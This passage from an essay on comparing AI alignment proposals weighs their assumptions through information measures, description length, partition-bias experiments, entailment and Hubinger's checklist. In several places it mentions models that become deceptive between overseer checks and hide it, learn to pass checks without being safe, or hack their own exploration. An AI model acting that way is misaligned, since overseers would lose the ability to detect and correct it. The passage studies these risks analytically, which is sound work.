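A count gives every assumption on a list the same weight. "Raters recognise good performance on every task" counts as one assumption, and so does "raters recognise good performance on Tuesdays". If each assumption were weighted by how much it claims, the number of items might stop mattering, because splitting an assumption would produce lighter ones with the same total weight.

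### Two measures of content

The content of a claim is how much it rules out. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, proposed two ways to measure it numerically. Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be any of four types, so the census has 4³ = 64 possible results. "a is a young man and b is a young woman" fits four of these results, one for each type c could be, and rules out the other sixty.

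They then assign a probability to each result and define, for any claim S:

- cont(S) = 1 − P(S), which is the total probability of the cases that S rules out
- inf(S) = −log₂ P(S), which is measured in bits

If all 64 results are equally likely, the claim about a and b has a probability of 1/16. Its cont is 15/16. Its inf is 4 bits, because halving 1 four times gives 1/16.

When all cases are equally likely, cont is the proportion of cases that a claim excludes. The longest irredundant list has one item for each excluded case. Adding the irrelevant question about the internet doubles both the number of excluded cases and the total number of cases, so the longest list doubles in length while the cont of "A and B and C" stays at 7/8.

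Both measures assign a logical truth no content and a contradiction the maximum, which is 1 for cont and infinity for inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel remark that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". A claim has at least as much content as any claim it entails. Both measures rank claims in the same order, because both increase as a claim's probability decreases.

It seems natural that the joint content of two unrelated claims should be the sum of their separate contents, but cont and inf add up under different senses of "unrelated". Cont adds up when the claims exclude no case in common, and inf adds up when learning one claim doesn't change the probability of the other. Two uncertain claims can't meet both conditions, because if they are independent, there is some chance that both are false, and both exclude that case.

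Suppose several independent claims are each 50% likely. Under cont, the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Under inf, each adds one bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel decided that people's intuitions about amounts of information were inconsistent, and they kept both measures.

### The same total however the list is split

Take A (the raters are good judges) and B (the reward model is faithful) again. Suppose P(A) = 1/2 and P(B | A) = 1/4. Then "A and B" has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits.

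Friedman's recipe splits it into "A" and "if A, then B". The conditional is false only when A is true and B is false, which has probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The conditional is therefore true with probability 5/8 and carries about 0.68 bits by itself. A carries 1 bit, so the sum is about 1.68 bits. If reviewers added up the bits for each item, an author could almost halve the total by splitting.

The remedy is to measure what each assumption adds to the ones before it. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the relative content of B given A as inf(A and B) − inf(A), and show that it equals −log₂ P(B | A). Once A is assumed, "if A, then B" is true exactly when B is, so its probability given A is 1/4 and it adds 2 bits. The total is again 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

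This works for every list because of the chain rule of probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The left side depends only on the cases in which every assumption on the list is true, so equivalent lists have the same total.

| List | Bits for each item by itself | Sum | Bits each item adds to the earlier ones | Sum |
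|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A; if A, then B | 1; 0.68 | 1.68 | 1; 2 | 3 |
| If A, then B; A | 0.68; 1 | 1.68 | 0.68; 2.32 | 3 |

The list of seven also has the same total as A, B and C. If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely, both lists total 3 bits. The first of the seven items adds only 0.19 bits, each later item adds more than the one before, and the last adds a full bit. Padding a list adds no bits, because an item that follows from the earlier ones is certain once they are assumed.

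In the last row of the table, A adds 1 bit if it comes first and 2.32 bits if it comes second, so an assumption's weight depends on its place in the order. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which assumption carries most of the risk, because different orderings of the same list will give different answers.

Ignoring the other items can cause much larger errors than the one in the table. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe two claims that carry 1 bit each but 6 bits together. To illustrate, suppose a king is equally likely to be on any of a chessboard's 64 squares.

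- The king is in the bottom half of the board.
- The king is on a1, the bottom left corner, or in the top half but not on h8, the top right corner.

Each claim is true of 32 squares, but only a1 fits both. Two assumptions that each look mild can therefore be very demanding together.

Cont handles Friedman's pair without conditional probabilities. A has a cont of 1/2 and "if A, then B" has a cont of 3/8, and their sum, 7/8, is the cont of "A and B". Adding works here because the two items exclude no cases in common. It fails for the more natural list "A; B". If B is independent of A, A has a cont of 1/2 and B has a cont of 3/4. Their sum is 5/4, which is more than the cont of a contradiction, 1, because it counts twice the cases in which both are false.

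### What the total measures

Three bits is another way of writing a probability of 1/8, so ranking alignment methods by the total content of their assumptions is the same as ranking them by the probability that all their assumptions are true. The ranking depends only on these probabilities, not on the number of assumptions listed.

Suppose a reader gives each of debate's seventeen assumptions a 95% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, and gives each of ARC's five an 80% chance. Debate's total is 1.26 bits and ARC's is 1.61, so debate assumes less despite its longer list. Merging the seventeen assumptions into four leaves the total at 1.26, so the comparison no longer depends on how the list is divided. But if another reader gives debate's assumptions 90% instead of 95%, debate's total rises to 2.58 bits and the comparison reverses.

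This measure does better than a count in some of the earlier problem cases. When two good experiments raised the probability of the bundle "the training signal is accurate" from 25% to 85.5%, Friedman's rule raised the bundle's count from one to two, but its content given the evidence fell from 2 bits to 0.23. The measure also handles hybrid encryption correctly. If two schemes are each independently 90% likely to be secure, assuming that a particular one is secure has a content of 0.15 bits. A hybrid needs at least one of them to be secure, which is 99% likely, so that assumption has a content of only about 0.01 bits.

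Weighting assumptions this way doesn't stop authors from assuming their conclusion. Merging A, B and C leaves the score unchanged, but authors can improve it by replacing all three with the weaker claim "this method works".

### Where the probabilities come from

Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to derive the probabilities from logic, before seeing any evidence. Their rules treat all the basic terms of a language alike, and each term like its opposite. A simple claim such as "a is male" therefore has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit, and n such claims joined together, each using a different basic term, carry n bits.

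These rules bring the counting problem back, because the number of bits equals the number of basic claims. As with Gemes's rule, whether "the training signal is accurate" scores 1 or 2 depends on the choice of vocabulary.

Fixing the vocabulary doesn't settle the probabilities either. If all 64 census results are equally probable, which is the simplest choice, then learning that a and b are both men leaves the chance that c is a man at 50%. You could never learn about the next case from earlier ones, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel consider this choice unacceptable as a final method. They ask for probabilities under which one instance of a property makes another more likely. Many assignments do that, and they give different amounts of content.

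Mathematical assumptions are also a problem for this theory. "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information under it, because the sentence is true in every possible case. Naor's assumption that no program can factor certain numbers within a given time is also a mathematical claim, so it has zero content if it is true and the content of a contradiction if it is false. Cryptographers call it an assumption because they don't know which it is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept that such sentences can inform a person in another sense, but their measures don't cover that sense.

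In practice, reviewers would have to use their own probabilities, based on whatever evidence they have. The total then measures how much doubt remains rather than how much the assumptions claim, so a bold claim with excellent evidence scores lower than a modest claim with none. Someone choosing between plans probably does want to know how much doubt remains, but they could also just estimate the probability that all the assumptions are true.

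### Description length

Computer scientists also get probabilities without evidence by writing a hypothesis as a computer program and measuring the program's length in bits. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. A hypothesis with that weight has an inf of L bits, so its content equals its description length.

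Yudkowsky uses this idea in the essay *Occam's Razor* to explain why a short sentence may not be a simple explanation. His example is "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." Suppose you have seen the digits 0101010101 and want to send them to a friend in the shortest possible message. "Write 01 five times" describes them completely. If you blame the witch, you still have to say which digits she produced, so the message must contain all ten digits as well as the accusation.

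The word "witch" also sounds simple because people already have elaborate ideas about minds and motives, which a programmer would have to write out in full. Lewis's "everything is F" likewise seems simple until F is spelled out. In alignment, the same is true of "the model generalises as intended", since a program that could recognise what the developers intended in every situation would be enormous. Description length therefore reveals some bundled assumptions that a count misses, as it did with Piantadosi's single parameter.

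But the length depends on the programming language. A language could have "witch" as a basic instruction. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in U that produces x. The proof is short. Somebody can write an interpreter for V in the language U, and then put it in front of any V program to get a U program that produces the same output. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, and it doesn't depend on x.

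If one description of a large body of data takes a million bits and another takes two million, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes no difference to which is shorter. But lists of assumptions are short. Suppose two lists take 300 and 500 bits in U, and each language needs 1,000 bits to interpret the other. Translating into V could change each length by up to 1,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the lists will stay in the same order only if their lengths differ by more than 2,000 bits, and here they differ by 200. The theorem also doesn't give a value for c, which can be arbitrarily large if the language is odd enough. And K itself can't be calculated in general, because no program can find the shortest description of every string.

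One reply is to use the language people already speak. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the Norse would have done badly if they had swapped their language for the bare instructions of a theoretical computer, because their language contained useful knowledge about their surroundings. He thought English was a fine choice for the same reason. This seems right for people who share a language and a subject, but debate and ARC's plan don't share a vocabulary, so each would look shorter in its own terms than in the other's.

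Weighting assumptions by description length also conflicts with a basic rule of probability. "Raters recognise good performance on every task except poetry" is longer than "raters recognise good performance on every task", but it claims less and so can't be less probable. Solomonoff avoids this conflict because he assigns weights to complete programs that produce particular data, whereas assumptions are statements that can be true in many different ways. If reviewers ranked lists of assumptions by length, they would penalise an author for adding an honest exception.

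### A car that won't start

The chain rule guarantees the same total only if a person's probabilities obey it. Psychologists have found that people's judgements often change when the same possibilities are divided differently.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start and had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics saw a shorter tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those cases belonged under "all other problems".

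Those who saw the full tree put about 44 of the 100 cases in "all other problems" and the three branches that the shorter tree left out. Those who saw the shorter tree put only about 22 in "all other problems" and the rest in the branches they could still see. The two groups can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

So readers may not make up for an incomplete list of assumptions. Even if a list ends with "and there are no other important problems", as parts of the list for debate do, readers may give that item much less weight than they would give the same problems if they were listed.

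The usual explanation was that people judge causes by how easily they come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two others: that people are unsure which causes belong in which branch, and that they trust the tree to show the important ones. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that the existing explanations can't account for everything. They think people start by dividing the probability equally among the branches they see, then adjust it too little.

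One of their experiments distinguishes this from the explanation about what comes to mind. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, describe how people judged the chance that a business school other than Wharton would be the next to top a magazine's ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single option brought those schools to mind but did not raise the probability people gave it. Listing each school as a separate option raised the total.

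Fox and Clemen also tested ranges of numbers, where nobody could have forgotten a possibility. They asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement professionally, how likely the society's membership in five years was to fall in each of five ranges. Half of them were given one range above 1,000, and the others were given four. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

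MBA students with training in probability estimated how likely two share indexes were to end the year in each of four ranges. "4,000 or below" was either one of the four ranges or split into three of them. For the Jakarta index, which most students knew nothing about, the median probability for "4,000 or below" was 25% when it was one range and 75% when it was three, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the four ranges gives. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

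### How much of a judgement comes from the list?

A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of an equal division and what the person actually believes:

judged probability = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, use a linear model of this general kind to look for ways to reduce the bias. Dividing the same possibilities in two different ways gives two equations, which can be solved for w and the belief. For the society's members, the equal shares are 20% and 80%, so 0.12 = 0.2w + (1 − w) × belief and 0.27 = 0.8w + (1 − w) × belief. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.15 = 0.6w, so w is 25% and the belief is about 9%.

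| Judgement | As one range | As several ranges | w | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 100% | Can't be recovered |
| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 25% | 9% |

These are rough illustrations, because the two medians in each row come from different people. They do show a pattern Fox and Clemen report across their studies, where the bias is smaller when people know more. But it didn't disappear even among experts on decision-making.

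The results apply most directly when a reader has to divide 100% among alternatives, such as when judging which assumption will be to blame if a method fails. An equal division gives C half the blame when the list is "the training signal is accurate; C", but a third when the first assumption is split into A and B. A funder who divides research money in the same proportions would give less to work on C because of the split.

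Assumptions can all be true or all be false, however, so a reader who judges each one separately chooses between "true" and "false" each time. A reader who knows nothing and divides the probability equally gives each assumption 50%. A list with one assumption then has a probability of 1/2, a list with three has 1/8, and a list with seven has less than 1%. In bits, the totals are 1, 3 and 7, so weighting by content gives the same result as counting.

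Splitting a list of assumptions also changes the total for a reader who knows something about them, though by less than for one who knows nothing. Suppose she believes that A, B and C are independent and each 90% likely, so the probability that all three are true is 73%. If w is 25%, she will give them 67% when she judges them as a single assumption, which is 0.57 bits. When she judges them separately, she will give each 80%, which multiplies to 51%, or 0.97 bits. Splitting the list raises the total by about two thirds, although her beliefs haven't changed.

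### Wording alone

In experiments on wording in 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found evidence that people's probability estimates for a single claim drift towards 50%. The sentence "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" can lead people to think of two possibilities, that it will or it won't, while "The hottest day of the week will be Sunday" can lead them to think of seven. The median estimates were 30% for the first wording and 15% for the second, although both are true in the same cases.

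Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans online. The medians were 24% and 15% for a question about Sunday's temperature, and 70% and 50% for a question about whether an applicant would get a job that ten out of a hundred applicants would be offered. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original, and two didn't appear, one for a question about which share would rise most and the other for a choice between a certain $10 and a $50 bet on that share. In 2003, 23% took the bet with one wording and 11% with the other, but this time 21% and 24% did.

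Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies met the standard they had set in advance. However, *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the result as mixed. Ding and Feldman tested only wording, so their results aren't direct evidence about the larger effects that Fox and Clemen found by changing the branches. But the wording studies are the closer comparison for assumptions judged one at a time, and they suggest a real but modest pull towards 50%.

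### Splitting what people care about

Reviewers could also skip probabilities and rate how important each assumption is. Decision analysts do something like this when they help people compare options such as jobs or building sites. They ask people how much weight each objective should have, often after dividing the objectives into more specific attributes.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether splitting attributes changes the weights people give them. People weighted attributes under three objectives, which were divided into three, four, five or six attributes in total. The parts divided in more detail got significantly more weight. This happened with several methods of measuring weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements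 of whole options instead of asking about each attribute.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, later objected that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights even if nobody in the group has equal weights. If one person weights two attributes at 80 and 20 and another at 20 and 80, the average is 50 and 50. An equal average therefore doesn't prove that anyone started from an equal division. This objection has less force against the Jakarta result, where the median student gave exactly the equal share.

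The experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute can also lower its weight. The suggested reason is that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of importance and only partly reflect how large the differences are. Suppose someone gives 10 points to the least important attribute, 20 to the next and 30 to the one above that. Cost matters more to her than location, so cost gets 20 of the 30 points, or 67%. Now split cost into rent and wages:

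- If rent and wages each matter more to her than location, they get 30 and 20 of the 60 points, and cost rises to 83%.
- If each matters less than location, they get 20 and 10, and cost falls to 50%.

Splitting an assumption into several can lead readers to give it more weight or less, even though nothing new is assumed. This makes the weights unreliable for comparing lists of assumptions.

### Correcting for the split

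Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a way to estimate this bias and correct the weights for it. They model people as first giving equal weight to everything in each group and then adjusting too little towards their real preferences.

Reviewers of safety arguments could borrow the idea by asking about the same assumptions in two forms. If a reader gives 67% to "A and B and C" as a single claim, but gives 80% to each of the three separately and considers them independent, her answers are inconsistent. The mixture model then gives a w of about 25% and corrects her probability for each assumption back to 90%. Asking both ways takes more of the reader's time, and the correction works only if the model describes her correctly.

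The two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's probability ranges depended on how a list was divided. Asking readers for ranges instead of single numbers seems a simpler solution, but it may not remove this effect, even though a reader who knows nothing could answer "between 0% and 100%" however the list is divided.

None of these corrections helps much with the assumptions that people know least about. For the Jakarta index, w was 100%, so the students' answers reflected only the number of branches they had been shown. If reviewers know as little about whether a future agent will hack its own exploration, a correction has no underlying belief to recover.

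## Comparing the strength of premises without counting them

Weighting assumptions by content only partly avoids the problem with counting, because a reader's probabilities can shift when someone divides the list differently. Some comparisons need neither counts nor probabilities. A safety argument's premise, as the term is used here, is the conjunction of everything the argument assumes. Premise S is *stronger* than premise T if S entails T and T does not entail S. For example, "raters recognise good performance on every task" is stronger than "raters recognise good performance on every task except poetry", since anyone who assumes the first also assumes the second. If two arguments reach the same conclusion, the one with the weaker premise assumes less.

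### Why rewriting a list can't change the order

Three things follow from this definition:

1. Splitting and merging don't change the cases in which the whole list is true, so they can't make a premise stronger or weaker. The lists of one, three and seven RLHF assumptions all have the same strength.
2. If S entails T, then T is at least as probable as S, whatever probabilities a reader starts with. T is true in all of S's cases and perhaps in some others, so P(T) = P(S) + P(T and not S), and the last term can't be negative.
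3. If S does not entail T, there is a case in which S is true and T is false. A reader who is nearly certain of that case will find S more probable than T.

S entails T exactly when no reader could find S more probable than T, whatever probabilities they assign. Comparing premises by entailment therefore doesn't require choosing whose probabilities to use, but it leaves two premises unranked if readers could disagree about which is more probable.

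### What hashing does to the premise

The password system that stores hashes instead of passwords shows how a list can get longer while the premise gets weaker. Three claims matter:

- R: nobody reads the password file.
- H: nobody can reverse the hash.
- G: the passwords are hard to guess.

G is included because a thief who has the hashes can hash guesses on his own computer and look for a match, with no login screen to limit his tries. In MIRI's dialogue, Amber asks what happens if somebody uses "password" as their password.

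The old system, which only hides the file, needs R. The new one hashes the passwords and still hides the file, so it needs "R, or both H and G". R entails this, but this doesn't entail R, because a thief might read the file and find nothing he can use. The new premise is therefore weaker. Written out as a list, though, it has two items:

- If somebody reads the file, they can't reverse the hashes in it.
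- If somebody reads the file, the passwords are hard to guess.

Neither item follows from the other, so the count has gone from one to two. Suppose R, H and G are independent, with probabilities of 90%, 99% and 80%. For comparison, a third design hashes the passwords but lets anyone read the file.

| Design | Premise | Items | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the file | R | 1 | 90% |
| Hash the passwords, leave the file open | H and G | 2 | 79% |
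| Hash the passwords and hide the file | R, or both H and G | 2 | 98% |

The last premise is weaker than either of the others, so every reader should find it at least as probable. Neither of the first two is weaker than the other. With these numbers, hiding the file is safer than hashing alone, but a reader who gives G 95% would get 94% for hashing alone and prefer it. So the argument for hashing is independent of readers' probabilities only when hashing is used together with hiding.

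Even that case assumes that hashing creates no new way to break in. A hash function that turned every password into the same value would let anyone log in without access to the file. Nobody would choose such a function, but if that were a real possibility, the new premise would need a further clause, and R would no longer entail the premise.

### Removing an assumption or shortening the list

An author has really removed an assumption if the new premise is true in every case where the old one was, and in at least one case where the old one was false. With hashing, the extra case is one where a thief copies the file but can't use it. An author who merges A, B and C into "the training signal is accurate, and the model generalises as intended" can't point to such a case, unless the vague wording has changed what the list assumes.

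In the dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that discovers new capabilities. He wants it to wait for an operator's approval before using them. The alternative is to rely on the operator to watch the system and press a suspend button. The suspend button requires the operator to react before anything goes wrong, while the approval design is still safe if the operator has fallen asleep. Both designs assume that the mechanism works as intended.

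The comparison is fair only if both arguments reach the same conclusion. Deleting C from the RLHF list weakens the premise, but A and B alone don't show that the system will be safe. Like weighting by content, the ordering favours an author who assumes only that "this method works", so reviewers need a separate rule against that.

### Fallbacks

Adding the hash raised the chance of security from 90% to 98%. If R, H and G were listed as three requirements, it would seem to have lowered that chance to about 71%, their joint probability. That list wrongly joins a fallback to the main defence with "and" instead of "or". Counting both hardness assumptions behind a hybrid encryption scheme makes the same mistake.

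Joining fallbacks with "or" shows that they help, but not how much. Coral describes an amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them all in sequence, sure that at least one will hold. An NSA intern cracks the result in an afternoon. The premise that at least one of the twenty codes is unbreakable is weaker than the claim that any particular one is, but it is hardly more probable if the same technique breaks them all. Coral therefore wants one main defence that should work by itself, with fallbacks only if they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack.

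### How often does the ordering apply?

Debate and ARC's plan can't be ordered by the strength of their premises. All seventeen of debate's assumptions could be true even if nobody ever builds ARC's estimators, and ARC's tools could work even if agents trained by debate hack their exploration. The two versions of debate can't be ordered either, because each can work where the other fails.

Three yes-or-no claims give eight cases. A premise can be true in any selection of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible premises and 32,640 pairs. In 6,305 of those pairs, or 19%, one premise is stronger than the other. For n cases, the number of such pairs is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ. Each case can make both premises true, only the weaker one, or neither, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, and in 2ⁿ of these the two premises are identical. With the 128 cases that come from Dung and Mai's seven failure modes, the share falls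 to about one pair in five quadrillion.

This is too pessimistic, because real premises aren't random selections of cases. If every premise just says that certain of the seven failure modes won't occur, then one premise is stronger than the other in about a quarter of the possible pairs. Dung and Mai's table can be read the same way, without adding up the bad marks. One method assumes less than another if all its bad marks are in columns where the other has them too, and the other has at least one more.

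### Worley's ranking

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) tries to choose between assumptions by similar reasoning. Wrongly trusting a method may cause a catastrophe, which is worse than the time researchers lose by rejecting a method that would have worked. Worley calls the catastrophic mistake a false positive and recommends the assumptions that make it least likely.

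One of the paper's cases is whether to assume that advanced AI systems will have minds. Methods that work on a system's algorithms and behaviour should work either way, but methods that engage with its understanding of the world will probably fail if it has no mind. So it seems safer to design for a system without a mind.

Worley then reverses this conclusion because of "Goodhart's curse", in which a measure of what people want becomes less accurate when they optimise for it. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Worley expects methods based on algorithms and behaviour to fail in this way, and so recommends designing for a system with a mind.

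The first argument wasn't enough because neither of the full premises entails the other. One is "methods based on algorithms and behaviour can align the system", and the other is "the system has a mind, and methods that engage with it can align the system". Comparing them therefore requires judging which methods are more likely to succeed. Worley's judgement is open to doubt because people would still need some measure of whether a mind's values had turned out right, and Goodhart's curse could affect that measure too.

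Worley later used the same approach to rank three broad ways of aligning AI, from least to most risky:

1. Ambitious value learning: build AI that learns what people want and gives it to them.
2. Iterated distillation and amplification: let people and an AI system work together, train a new system to match what they can do together, and repeat. Worley includes debate here.
3. Normative embedded agency: build AI that follows norms of decision-making that keep its decisions in line with human interests. Worley concedes that nobody is likely to try this in isolation.

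Only the argument for putting value learning ahead of amplification looks like a comparison of premises. Worley argues that amplification also has to infer what people care about by observing them, and that it runs a further risk that the system will optimise for other things as it becomes more capable. If so, anything that makes value learning fail also makes amplification fail. But one risk Worley lists for value learning is that no rule may exist for learning the values of arbitrary people. A defender of amplification could reply that, even then, people who check and correct a system at every step might keep it safe.

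The other two comparisons are matters of degree. Worley puts amplification ahead of embedded agency because people can stop and check between steps. Worley also puts value learning ahead of embedded agency, because value learning needs norms for less of what the system does, and makes this comparison partly to check that the ranking isn't circular. Entailments would not need such a check, because if S entails T and T entails U, then S entails U.

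### The same four questions for every proposal

When premises are not ordered, a fixed checklist at least stops the length of each author's list from mattering. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective used in training, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective?
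- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford this training without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for?

Hubinger asks the same four questions of every proposal, so only the answers can distinguish them. He answers in prose, without scores or an overall ranking. This is fortunate, because an average score would depend on how many questions he chose to ask. He split competitiveness in two because he found the concept murky, so averaging scores for the four answers would give it half the weight, rather than the third it would have had as a single question.

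The answers also rest on very different evidence. On performance, debate is supported by a theorem that, in one version, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in a very large class. Hubinger warns that the theorem may have little bearing on real models, which are never arbitrarily strong. In microscope AI, people train a model only to predict, then study what it has learned and make the decisions themselves. Its performance depends on how the economy uses advanced AI, and it competes well if the main use is to inform a small number of important decisions.

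Microscope AI also shows why a reader shouldn't reject a proposal just because it fails one item on a checklist. Hubinger thinks it probably fails on outer alignment, because a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. But the proposal includes tools for looking inside the model and halting if it is optimising for anything, and if those tools work, the failure may never matter in practice. He gives a similar answer for STEM AI, which would learn only from science, engineering and mathematics problems. In both proposals, success on inner alignment can make up for failure on outer alignment.

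Two similar proposals on Hubinger's list have the same answers on outer alignment and performance. Both train a model to imitate a person who has the model's help. In one, an overseer checks the model from time to time, so the model may become deceptive between checks and then hide it. In the other, the developers train the model directly on the overseer's verdicts, which might prevent deception from arising but might also teach the model to pass the checks without being safe. Even for proposals this similar, the checklist doesn't show which danger is worse, so the reader has to judge.

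### Versions of a proposal and of a moral theory

Five of Hubinger's eleven proposals have "amplification" in their names, so the number of proposals also depends on how finely we divide them. This could matter to a funder who supports only the proposal most likely to be the best. Suppose she gives amplification a 40% chance and debate a 15% chance. If she divides the 40% equally among five variants, each gets 8%, and she funds debate instead.

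Moral philosophers have the same problem. According to a view called My Favourite Theory, people who are unsure which moral theory is true should follow the one they find most credible. On this view, someone who is 60% confident in duty-based ethics and 40% confident in utilitarianism should follow duty-based ethics. But if she splits her 60% equally between two versions of duty-based ethics, each version gets 30%, so she should follow utilitarianism instead.

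In 2014, the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the view with a rule for telling theories apart. Two versions of a theory count as different only if they could recommend different acts in a situation the person might face. If she is certain that they never will, she should treat them as one theory and add their probabilities.

The rule has the advantage of not depending on wording, but it divides theories very finely. Two versions of duty-based ethics that disagree about a single unlikely promise count as two theories, even when she is deciding a question on which they agree. With enough small disagreements, her favourite theory could have 2% of her confidence while all the others condemn what it recommends. The number of theories also depends on her circumstances. Two theories that disagree only about organ transplants could count as one theory for a shepherd and two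 for a surgeon.

A similar rule for assumptions would treat two as separate if developers would respond differently to the failure of each, but this would allow almost any split. It would separate A from B, since developers would replace poor raters but retrain an unfaithful reward model. It would also separate assumptions about raters' accuracy on weekdays and at weekends, since developers would respond differently to those failures too.

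People can avoid the difficulty by adding up the probabilities of all the theories that permit an act, instead of choosing a favourite theory. Splitting a theory then divides its probability but leaves the total the same. The funder could likewise ask how likely a piece of research is to help, whichever proposal turns out to be best.

### Judging pairs directly

Reviewers could also skip the lists and just say which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree when they do this. The proposals were for empirical research projects, which are much narrower than whole alignment methods.

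Ten researchers took part, and four of them scored each of 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave scores from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had not been in the same discussion. For proposals that answered the same research question, the results were:

| Preferences | Agreement |
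|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Coin flips would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers as a whole did hardly better than chance, and discussion alone didn't help. The 68% figure comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons, and the 83% figure comes from fewer than twenty.

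The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, including many that answer different questions. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

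The researchers' discussions show why they disagreed. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. So judges who compare pairs directly still make uncertain assumptions, but don't write them down.

More time might help, at least with the misreadings. Researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

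Experts can also agree and be wrong. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring judgements about experiments against measured results, and on that test the best model beats the experts. Nobody can yet check judgements about alignment methods for superhuman systems this way, because the results would come only after somebody had built such a system.
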